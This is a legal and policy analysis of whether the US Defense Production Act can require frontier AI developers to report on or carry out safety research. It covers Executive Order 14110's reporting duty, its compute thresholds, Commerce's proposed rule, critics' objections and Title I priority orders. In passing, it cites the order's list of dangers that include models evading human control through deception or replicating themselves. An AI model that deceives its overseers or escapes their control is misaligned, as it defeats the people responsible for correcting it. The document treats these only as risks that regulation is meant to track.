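# The Defense Production Act and emergency powers as a legal basis for AI safety obligations in the United States

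## What the Defense Production Act is and what it could be asked to do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA, or "the Act") is a United States statute that lets the president steer private industry for national defense. The government can use it to put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, control how materials and services are distributed, pay for new production capacity, and demand information from businesses. Recent presidents have applied it to vaccines, munitions, minerals and energy. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that relied on the Act to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act's stronger powers against the AI company Anthropic. None of this settled whether a president could use the Act to make a frontier developer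 (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) carry out safety research, or whether Congress would have to pass a new law.

### Where a presidential order gets its force

A president's order to a private company must rest on a statute or on the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running through a threatened strike. The Defense Production Act, then less than two years old, contained a procedure for taking property, but the administration thought it too slow and relied instead on Truman's authority as president and commander in chief. The Court held the seizure unlawful.

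This rule also applies to executive orders. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials about how to use powers the president already has, and it does not add to those powers. If an agency sends a developer a demand under an executive order that cites section 705 of the Act, the developer can ask a court whether section 705 covers that demand, and the order does not settle the question.

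### From seven titles to three

Congress enacted the DPA on September 8, 1950, in the third month of the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, traces it to the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The 1942 act allowed the president to put government contracts ahead of private ones, make companies accept and perform them, allocate materials and facilities, and obtain records and reports. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945, and Truman asked Congress to restore it when the fighting in Korea began.

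The original Act had seven titles and gave the president broad power over the economy. Title II let him requisition property, Title IV let him fix wages and prices, Title V dealt with labor disputes, and Title VI covered consumer and real estate credit. Congress let all four lapse by the middle of 1953 and repealed them in 2009. The House and Senate committees that oversee banking still handle the Act because it once covered credit and prices. The U.S. Army Heritage and Education Center's *Defense Production Act 1950 2020* describes how later amendments reduced the president's ability to intervene broadly in the economy but left him the authority to direct funding. Section 104 now prohibits wage or price controls under any part of the Act unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution.

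The loss of Title II matters most for AI, because the Act no longer gives the government the power to requisition a developer's data center or model and run its own safety experiments on it. Any use of the Act now has to rest on the three titles that remain.

Title I of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), on priorities and allocations, contains the act's main compulsory powers. Section 101 authorizes the president to require companies to accept and perform contracts that promote the national defense ahead of their other work. A contract with this priority rating is called a rated order. The section also authorizes the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means controlling how companies distribute or use them beyond any single contract. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison for an individual, or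 both.

Title III lets the government make or guarantee loans, buy products, commit to buy them later, pay subsidies, and install equipment in private plants, but no company has to take part. This title has grown fastest. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts $952 million in appropriations for it over fiscal years 2010 to 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts funding for the Act since fiscal 2020 at no less than $13.1 billion, including $10 billion for the pandemic, and reports that the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027.

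Title VII, "General Provisions", contains much of what an AI order would need. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department conducts these studies, known as industrial base assessments, through mandatory surveys of companies. Section 707 shields a company from damages for complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so a developer that doubts an order is valid takes less risk by obeying it than by refusing.

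Section 708, in Title VII, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors that give participants a defense to antitrust claims. President Trump invoked this section in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together over supply bottlenecks, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

### What counts as national defense

All the major powers of the Act depend on the meaning of "national defense". In 1950 the term meant the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other government departments concerned with defense. Congress has since extended it well beyond the military. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the main additions were emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and help for other countries' critical infrastructure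 in 2009.

The definition of "national defense" is now in section 702(14). It covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Section 702(2) defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which here includes the economy and public health or safety.

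This wording gives a drafter some basis for AI safety obligations. Testing whether a model could help an attacker break into the electric grid is arguably part of protecting the grid, and the Act's definition of homeland security includes reducing vulnerability to terrorism. The president may also designate any technology as essential to the national defense, which makes it a "critical technology" under section 702(3). The definition of "services" covers work needed to develop or use items derived from a critical technology.

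A lawyer for the developer would answer that none of these definitions mentions software or artificial intelligence, and that "directly related" must exclude some things. The text plausibly covers an order meant to prevent cyberattacks on power stations, but it is a poor fit for one meant to make chatbots more truthful.

A safety rule that meets this test can still lack legal authority, because the definition limits the purposes for which the president may use the Act's powers but doesn't grant any powers. The usual example of how far the Act can stretch is the pandemic, when both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to prioritize vaccine contracts. Those were contracts to buy a product, and section 101 expressly covers contracts. A rule about how a company runs its own research needs a section that authorizes that kind of rule, however closely the research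 is connected to national defense.

### Who acts for the president

Congress gave most of these powers to the president, who can delegate them to department heads. The standing delegation is Executive Order 13603, *National Defense Resources Preparedness*, which President Obama issued in March 2012. It divides the Title I power by type of resource. The Agriculture Department has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transport, Defense has water, and Commerce has everything else. The order doesn't specifically assign AI models or the computing power to train them to any of the other departments, so an order about them would ordinarily rest on Commerce's authority, even when the Pentagon is the customer.

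Section 101(d) requires every agency head with delegated Title I power to issue final rules, after public notice and comment, that set the standards and procedures for using it. Section 705 requires the president to issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal agency already has adequate data. A company could challenge an AI order for failing to meet these requirements without disputing that AI safety is part of national defense.

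### Four obligations, from lightest to heaviest

AI safety research is work to find, understand and reduce the ways AI systems cause harm. It includes red-team testing (structured attempts to find harmful or unsafe behavior in a model), studying why a model behaves as it does, and developing methods for keeping it within limits that people set. The argument for compelling this research is that developers have too little incentive to do it voluntarily, because much of the benefit goes to the public while the developer bears the cost, and a developer that diverts computing power to safety may fall behind rivals that do not.

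One can accept that argument and still object to using a mobilization statute. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, written against the 2023 order, complained that the industry had little agreement on what "safe, reliable, and effective" AI means and Congress even less, so officials would set the standard under wartime powers. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", but mainly criticizes its use for subsidies. The complaint about standards is stronger for AI, especially as obligations become more demanding. A company can report what it does without an agreed definition of safety research, but enforcing a quota of safety research would require deciding what counts toward it.

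A reporting order is the least demanding kind. It requires a company to supply information, perhaps on its largest training runs, its security measures or the results of tests it has already done, but not to change what it builds. Section 705 is the natural basis for such an order, and the 2023 order used the Act in this way. The dispute is over whether the reporting serves a purpose allowed by Section 705, which covers information "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act, along with studies of industrial capacity. Finding out whether a model is dangerous may fall under neither.

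A duty to run specified tests goes further because the company must produce information that does not yet exist. The government might require a developer to check, before release, whether a model can help plan an attack on a water system, and to hand over the findings. Section 705 authorizes the president to require reports and record-keeping, to inspect "premises or property", and to take sworn testimony, but it does not list ordering a company to conduct an experiment. A drafter might argue that a report can include test results, or that inspecting property lets government testers examine the model themselves, but Congress wrote those words with ledgers and factories in mind.

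The government could pay developers for safety work. An agency would write a contract for a defined service, such as evaluating a model the agency plans to deploy or building a tool to detect misuse, give the contract a priority rating, and require the developer to perform it ahead of commercial work. This fits Title I better than a testing duty fits section 705, since it involves a buyer, a price and something to deliver. However, it costs public money and yields only the research that an agency knows how to specify in a contract.

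The heaviest obligation is a safety research floor, which would require a developer to devote at least a stated share of its computing power, staff or budget to safety research. A floor might, for example, reserve a tenth of a company's computing power for as long as the rule lasts. The company would choose the projects and bear the cost, and the government would buy and receive nothing. The most relevant language in the Act lets the president allocate services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president deems necessary. The hardest question that existing law presents here is whether that language covers a company's use of its own resources for its own research. Enforcing a floor would also require reporting, so any weakness in the power to demand information would weaken the floor.

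### The position in December 2026

No AI reporting duty under the Act is in force, and most of the Act will soon expire unless Congress extends it. The annual defense bill had set the expiry date at September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law, signed on September 2 according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, moved it to December 11 in a clause printed in the Congressional Record (2026). No further extension was in place at Thanksgiving. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), posted on December 3, describes the situation at that point, with the White House requesting another stopgap to March 31 and the next defense bill still unfinished. The September law extended the Act through a separate clause with its own date, so another stopgap would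 need a similar clause to extend it again. If Congress does nothing, the priority, allocation and financing powers lapse on December 11. The provisions on voluntary agreements and on protection from damages have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes, and the text of section 705 lets the president keep demanding information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect.

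## The 2023 order that made AI developers report, and whether the Act allowed it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of the order gave federal agencies tasks of their own, but section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to reach private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to "require" reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. Because the instruction went to the Secretary, a company did not have to report until the Commerce Department demanded it. The order is no longer in force, but its text and the rule that Commerce proposed under it are still the best guide to how an AI reporting duty might fit into the Act.

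### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself instead of from human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if the released version has safeguards.

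These companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- any current or planned work to train, develop or produce such a model, including physical and cyber protection of the training process
- who owns and holds the model weights (the numerical values that determine a model's outputs, so that anyone with a copy can run the model), and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team testing, and what the company did to meet safety objectives, such as fixes that improved the results

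Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they built AI models. Other parts of section 4.2 concerned the foreign customers of cloud providers and relied on a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

Commerce was supposed to define which models and clusters were large enough to require reporting. Until it did, the order applied interim thresholds. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. They also covered any cluster housed in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second.

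*The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the thresholds apply to "any model" above the line, while the list of required disclosures mentions only dual-use foundation models. The firm suggests that the drafters probably expected every model of that size to meet the definition. That assumption is reasonable at 10^26 operations but less safe for biological models, because a developer can use 10^23 operations to train a model with far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Such a developer could have argued that it had nothing to report.

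### What the thresholds meant in chips and days

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of the peak. Together they perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^19, operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the general threshold of 10^26. The developer would cross that threshold on the 29th day.

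The same chips would reach the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. A laboratory with 1,000 of them would take about three days, so this threshold could apply to organizations much smaller than the frontier developers. Morrison Foerster puts the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the general threshold. The firm also cites a *Time* report that officials set the general threshold to exclude existing models and cover the next generation.

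The cluster threshold depends on the hardware's peak speed, whether or not anyone uses it to train a large model. Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI training chip when Biden signed the order. Morrison Foerster cites its peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and at that speed about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold of 10^20. However, Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Most training runs don't use sparsity, and without it the peak speed is half as high, so reaching the threshold would take about 101,000 chips. Whether the owner of 70,000 H100s had to report would therefore depend on which peak speed was used.

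The order did not say which peak to use. Commerce chose the lower one by adding the words "without sparsity" in its proposed rule of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Neither document specifies the numerical precision, and an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a strict reader could still put the threshold at about 50,000 chips.

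| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, general | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Training run, mainly biological data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster peak | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No single-site condition |
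| Future activity | "Intent to develop", with no time limit | Plans for the next six months |

Morrison Foerster had predicted that some companies would build just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had once designed chips to fall just under export limits. A company can avoid a single-site condition by dividing a cluster between two buildings. The proposed rule would have counted both halves together if fast enough links joined them.

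### The surveys and the proposed rule

Commerce began with a survey, which it could issue faster than a regulation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent the mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It went to companies the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose.

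The proposed rule would have made this survey permanent. Any company, university or individual with a covered training run or cluster, or plans for one in the next six months, would have to email the bureau by the quarterly deadline of January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15. A developer planning a covered run for September would have to notify the bureau by April 15. The bureau would reply with questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a complete one. A developer that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

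The questions had to cover the three subjects in the order, along with "other information" on safety, reliability or risks to national security, and the bureau could add more topics. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one employee's time. Even at $500 an hour, the survey would cost the industry $2.5 million a year.

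The bureau asked for comments by October 11, 2024, on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how to store information that it called "extremely sensitive". Some commenters asked for more reporting. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. He recommended broader quarterly reports to show red-team results and safety practices more accurately, a confidential channel for workers at the covered companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order.

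### What section 705 allows

The order cites the Defense Production Act without naming a section. The proposed rule relies on section 705, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555 under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president may use its powers on "any person", as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act and of regulations or orders under it. Congress added a sentence in 2003 to confirm that the section covers industrial studies.

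A demand for information therefore has to serve either an industrial study or a power that the government holds under the Act, such as prioritizing contracts or paying for production capacity. It would be circular for the government to argue that Executive Order 14110 was itself an order under the Act, so that any information needed to carry it out qualified. The order can only be "under" the Act if some section of the Act authorizes what it requires, and section 4.2 of the order required only information.

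Section 705 also requires the government to define an inquiry's scope and check for existing data before it asks for information. Under its regulations, printed in *Industrial Base Surveys*, the Bureau of Industry and Security may not send a survey until it has established the scope and purpose, confirmed that they fit its authority under the Act, and checked that the questions do not duplicate data already available to it. The bureau's 2015 rule on industrial base surveys explains that data held by another agency do not block a survey if the bureau cannot get them.

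The Paperwork Reduction Act also bars penalties against a company for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. Commerce planned to use a number that already covered its industrial base surveys in general. That would have saved time, but it would have made the legality of the AI questions depend on the clearance for those surveys.

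The government can first subpoena a company that refuses to answer. If the company resists, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 also allows the government to seek an injunction against a violation. Willful refusal is a crime, with the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order. The maximum fine of $10,000 is trivial for a frontier developer, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from contempt and the risk that individual executives will be prosecuted. The bureau's regulations allow exemptions and short extensions, but requesting one does not suspend the deadline, and a nondisclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse a company from answering.

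Section 705 also bars the government from publishing or disclosing information that it considers confidential or that the company asks it to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding the information would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The bureau treats all survey answers as confidential. It is less clear whether Commerce may share the answers with other agencies. A paragraph on price-control data expressly barred disclosure to most other agencies until Congress repealed it in 1992, and the remaining text does not mention other agencies.

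Despite this protection, the reports still raised security concerns. At a March 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list" for espionage and cyberattacks. This is a serious argument about policy and data security, but it has little bearing on whether the Act permits the demand, since Congress chose to allow collection and protect the data with criminal penalties.

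Commerce gets its power to use section 705 from Executive Order 13603, the standing delegation issued in 2012. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) describes an order of March 13, 2026, that adjusted the delegations under it, so a drafter would need to check the current version.

### The case that the Act allowed it

The bureau has long used section 705 for industrial base assessments. Another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA, asks for a study of an industry or technology, and the bureau surveys the companies, universities and agencies likely to know about it. According to the 2015 rule, a survey may cover employment, research and development, suppliers, manufacturing processes, customers, finances and business strategy. A company can have to answer even if it is several transactions removed from any defense product. The argument for applying this power to AI is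 that if Commerce can ask a maker of raw materials about its research because its product may end up in a missile, it can also ask an AI developer about a model that may end up in one.

Commerce made this argument in the Federal Register notice of the proposed rule, which contains a fuller legal defense than the order. It noted that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and argued that defense suppliers will need dual-use foundation models to compete with foreign suppliers. It said the government therefore needs to know how many companies are building these models and what the models are like to decide whether to stimulate their development. This is close to an ordinary assessment, and it connects the questions to the Act's financing powers.

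Commerce then gave three reasons for asking about safety. A model that behaves unpredictably could cause accidents in military equipment, so the government needs to know how developers have tested it before deciding where defense suppliers can use it. A model that attackers can disable or manipulate is useless for defense, so the government needs to know how developers protect it. Adversaries may also use these models to build weapons, and test results would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures. On this view, safety is one of the qualities that make a product usable for defense, like the strength of a steel plate.

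The argument is weaker for defending against misuse than for supplying the military. Knowing that a model might help someone make a pathogen does little to show whether American industry can supply the armed forces. Commerce had a better basis for this part and did not use it. Its notice quotes the Act's definition of national defense but omits the sentence that adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection", even though section 4.2 expressly mentions protecting critical infrastructure. A future order that required reporting on misuse could rely on that sentence and on the reference to homeland security, and explain which decision under the Act the reports would inform.

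### The case against, and the replies

Opposition began before the survey went out. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), a press report republished by AllSides, describes a campaign by the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against the use of emergency powers to compel disclosure. In February 2024, 20 state attorneys general objected to the reporting regime in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, writing that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the letter at the March hearing and said the order turned a law meant to encourage production into one that restrained it.

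Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, set out the legal objections at the same hearing. He argued that the Act is an emergency law and that there was no emergency, since AI had been developing for decades and the United States was ahead (Chilson, 2024, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). Mace added that powers based on AI would never end because AI would not go away.

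This objection fails on the Act's text, because Section 705 does not require an emergency. The bureau also routinely surveys industries in peacetime. Even another critic's account of the Act contradicts the objection. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, quotes the Act's aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency".

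Chilson's argument about production is more substantial. He pointed out that the government mostly uses section 705 to find out where it should pay for more capacity, whereas section 4.2 did nothing to expand capacity and might discourage expansion. The order also covered companies with no government contract. The Washington Times (2024) reported his complaint that the order would let the government "surveil an entire industry" for risks unrelated to production. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply, and that past presidents had used the Act for physical goods and supply problems.

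Commerce can answer part of this by pointing out that it doesn't need to show a shortage before studying an industry's capabilities, because the study's purpose is to find out whether there is one. It can also survey companies that have no defense contracts. But the Act's sentence on industry studies refers to the ability of industry "to support the national defense", and the proposed rule applied to every developer above the thresholds, whether or not its model had any likely defense use. Commerce therefore has to argue that any model that large could be important for defense. That was easier to defend when at most 15 companies were above the thresholds than it would be if hundreds of ordinary commercial models crossed them.

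The strongest objection is that section 4.2 created permanent safety oversight, while an industrial base assessment studies a defined question and then ends. Mehra argues that the information would mainly help officials design future regulation. One of Commerce's own announcements supports her, because in it the Bureau of Industry and Security described the reports as vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". A lawyer challenging the rule would cite that statement prominently, since section 705 does not authorize Commerce to set safety standards for AI.

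However, section 705 permits the president to act "by regulation" and to require "reports and the keeping of such records", which are normal features of a continuing duty. Commerce called its plan an "ongoing assessment" of a fast-changing industry, where a single survey would soon be out of date. The proposed rule also set no safety standard, so a developer could report alarming test results and release the model the next day without breaking the rule. This makes it hard to call the rule a safety regulation in the usual sense, although companies might reasonably expect officials to act on such a report.

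The open-ended questions are harder to defend because their scope must be defined before companies are questioned. Under the proposed rule, the bureau would ask for "other information" about activities or risks of concern to national security, and could add topics later. A challenger could argue that the bureau would be defining the scope only after companies were already obliged to answer. The bureau could reduce this risk by approving a written scope for each quarter's questions, as its regulations already require for each survey.

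Mehra also argues, less convincingly, that the order rested on vague worries about ethics, transparency and bias unrelated to defense. Those worries appear in the order's general statements of purpose and policy, but Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure. The definition of a dual-use foundation model focuses on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

Mehra's proposed test for a lawful order is more useful. The order would need a concrete link to national defense capabilities, a focus on specific and identifiable threats, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. She takes the idea of a link from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court case about an order President Clinton issued under a procurement law. The case offers only loose support, because the court ruled on a different ground, that the order conflicted with federal labor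 law. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. So although she criticizes the 2023 order, she accepts that the Act can support some compulsory AI reporting. Her dispute with the Commerce Department is largely about how closely the questions must match a defense purpose.

Some critics also pointed to the role of Congress. Chilson noted that it was considering dozens of AI bills, but pending bills do not repeal an existing power. Mehra suggested that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, which concerns powers of vast economic significance, but asking at most 15 companies for about 5,000 hours of paperwork is a poor example of such a power. Jennifer Huddleston warned in her Cato Institute testimony, *White House Overreach on AI*, that a power claimed by one president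 is hard to take back and may pass to people with very different aims. Supporters at the hearing said less about the statute. Representative Gerald Connolly praised the order in his opening statement for balancing innovation with equity, but did not discuss the Act.

Section 4.2 may well have been lawful in part. Questions about computing clusters, planned training runs and the number of developers are the closest to an ordinary assessment, since they measure what the industry can produce. There is also a good case for questions about protecting model weights, because a defense buyer needs to know whether an adversary can steal or tamper with what it buys. The government would need to explain more carefully how it would use the results of tests for biological weapons or self-replication under the Act. A court would be most likely to strike down the catch-all request for other information.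 A drafter should therefore write each question as a separate provision with its own stated purpose, so that a court could strike down one and leave the others in force.

### Reporting a test and being made to run one

Critics often described section 4.2 as a testing mandate. In a passage Chilson quotes, the state attorneys general read it as requiring companies "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations" and report the results. The section's text supports this reading only weakly. It distinguishes between the periods before and after the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops technical standards, finished its guidance on red-team testing.

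Before that point, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on particular dangers, so it had nothing to report on a danger it had not tested for. The dangers were that a model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, could discover and exploit software flaws, could use software to influence real or virtual events, or could replicate itself.

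After that point, the order called for a model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". This could cover only tests that the company chose to run, or it could assume that every company would run them. The first reading fits the text better, because the order requires companies to provide information "regarding" results and describes the NIST guidelines as a way "to enable" developers to test. Under that reading, though, a developer could avoid reporting a dangerous ability by never testing for it.

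Commerce's proposed rule would have required companies to report test results but not to run tests. Its questions cover results in "relevant AI red-team testing" and drop the order's reference to NIST guidance, and the explanation refers to tests that the company "has conducted". A truthful answer that a company has run no such test should count as complete under the bureau's regulations, which treat an answer as inadequate when it does not fit the question or gives totals instead of the requested details.

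Industrial base surveys sometimes ask for forecasts, so companies already have to produce figures that did not exist in their files. The government could cite these surveys to argue that it can require model testing too. But an employee with a spreadsheet can estimate next year's output, while testing whether a model can help build a weapon may take a team of specialists, weeks of computing time and decisions about how hard to try to get the model to help. Reading "reports" in section 705 to include such an experiment would strain the word.

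Mehra's examples of lawful orders under the Act include requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. She does not identify the section that would authorize such an order. If the power exists, it is more likely to come from Title I than from section 705. A drafter who wants to stay within section 705 can still ask which dangers a company has tested for, which it has not, and why. Officials would then learn which dangers nobody has tested for, without ordering any tests.

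### No ruling on the reporting power

No court appears to have ruled on section 4.2. Mehra's brief of January 2025 relies on cases about other statutes and cites no decision on the reporting duty. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare 13 months after the order was revoked, mentions none either. The companies probably had little reason to sue. The burden of answering was small, the law kept the answers confidential, and, as Morrison Foerster noted, many leading developers had already agreed to make some disclosures voluntarily.

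Rozenshtein calls the reporting duty "far more modest" than the orders the Pentagon threatened in 2026, but thinks the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. That is true politically, and a government lawyer would certainly cite the precedent. But it has little legal weight, because it shows how one administration read the Act for about 15 months, the next administration abandoned the program, and no judge ruled on that reading.

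A voluntary program could also make it harder to justify a new reporting order under section 705. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for frontier models in an order that President Trump issued in 2026. The order rules out using the provision that creates the framework to impose mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. If developers give agencies useful information under the framework, Commerce would have more difficulty showing that it could not already obtain adequate data from another agency, as it must do before using section 705 to ask the same questions.

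## How priority orders and allocations work

The government can use Section 705 to find out what a company is doing and Title I of the Act to change it. Under Title I, the government can put its own orders ahead of the company's other work (priority orders) or control what the company does with its output and capacity (allocations). Agencies use priority orders hundreds of thousands of times a year. The government has seldom used allocations since the 1950s, though the second Trump administration has turned to them for metals and battery waste.

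### What section 101 authorizes

Section 101(a) gives the president the power to prioritize contracts and to allocate resources. To secure priority for a defense contract, he may require its "acceptance and performance" by anyone he finds capable of performing it. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Allocation, unlike priority and compelled acceptance, does not require a contract with a buyer and something to deliver.

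Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power. The government can make a company put a defense contract first, but it can't use a priority order to make an engineer take a job or stay in one.

Section 101(b) bars the president from using these powers to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that defense needs cannot be met any other way without disrupting the material's normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship". An ordinary priority order, which moves one buyer up the queue, needs neither finding. Presidents Trump and Biden both made the findings for pandemic supplies, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021). James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the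 Armed Forces, wrote this study of the Act and AI for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The condition in section 101(b) applies only to a "material". Section 101(c), a separate power over energy supplies that Congress added in 1975, requires findings before the president controls "materials, services, and facilities". The government could argue from this contrast that the president may allocate a service, such as cloud computing, without first finding that it is scarce. A company could answer that the Act defines materials to include products and the technical information or services ancillary to their use, a definition that might cover some of what an AI developer sells.

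The authority over energy could itself matter to AI. The government used it to direct energy sales during the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, and Baker suggests that a future president might use it to route electricity to server farms. This authority continues even if the rest of Title I expires, under the 1975 law that created it.

Under Section 104, the government cannot use Title I to make a private company assist in producing chemical or biological warfare capabilities, or have "other involvement" in them, unless the president or a cabinet-level official he designates authorizes it. An order to test whether an AI model can help design a pathogen would be defensive, but the wording is broad enough that a careful agency would obtain the authorization first.

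### From an approved program to a rated order

The Commerce Department runs the priority power through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, at 15 C.F.R. part 700. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) added homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection to the purposes an order can serve. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation (2025) includes the bureau's July 2024 changes. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2026), lists a further change in July 2026, so anyone drafting an order would need to work from the current text.

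Before any order can be placed for a program, Executive Order 13603 requires a cabinet secretary to determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense decides for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all others. A civilian program to protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks would probably need a determination from the Secretary of Homeland Security.

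Commerce lists the approved programs in a schedule to the regulation and gives each a symbol, such as A1 for military aircraft. It lets four agencies place rated orders for these programs: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. These agencies can also place orders on behalf of others.

An order for an approved program is rated either DO or DX. DO orders take precedence over all unrated work, and DX orders take precedence over both. At the Defense Department, only the secretary or deputy secretary can approve a DX order. The Commerce Department can override both ratings with a directive to a particular company.

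A valid rated order needs four things: the rating with its program symbol, a delivery date, the signature of an authorized person, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a delivery date. An agency would have trouble writing a rated order for a developer to improve a model's safety generally, with no defined product or date.

An agency can also add a rating to a contract it has already signed, and the supplier must give the work priority from the day it receives the change. But if an amendment significantly alters the supplier's production or delivery schedule, the amended order counts as a new one, and the supplier may again accept or reject it.

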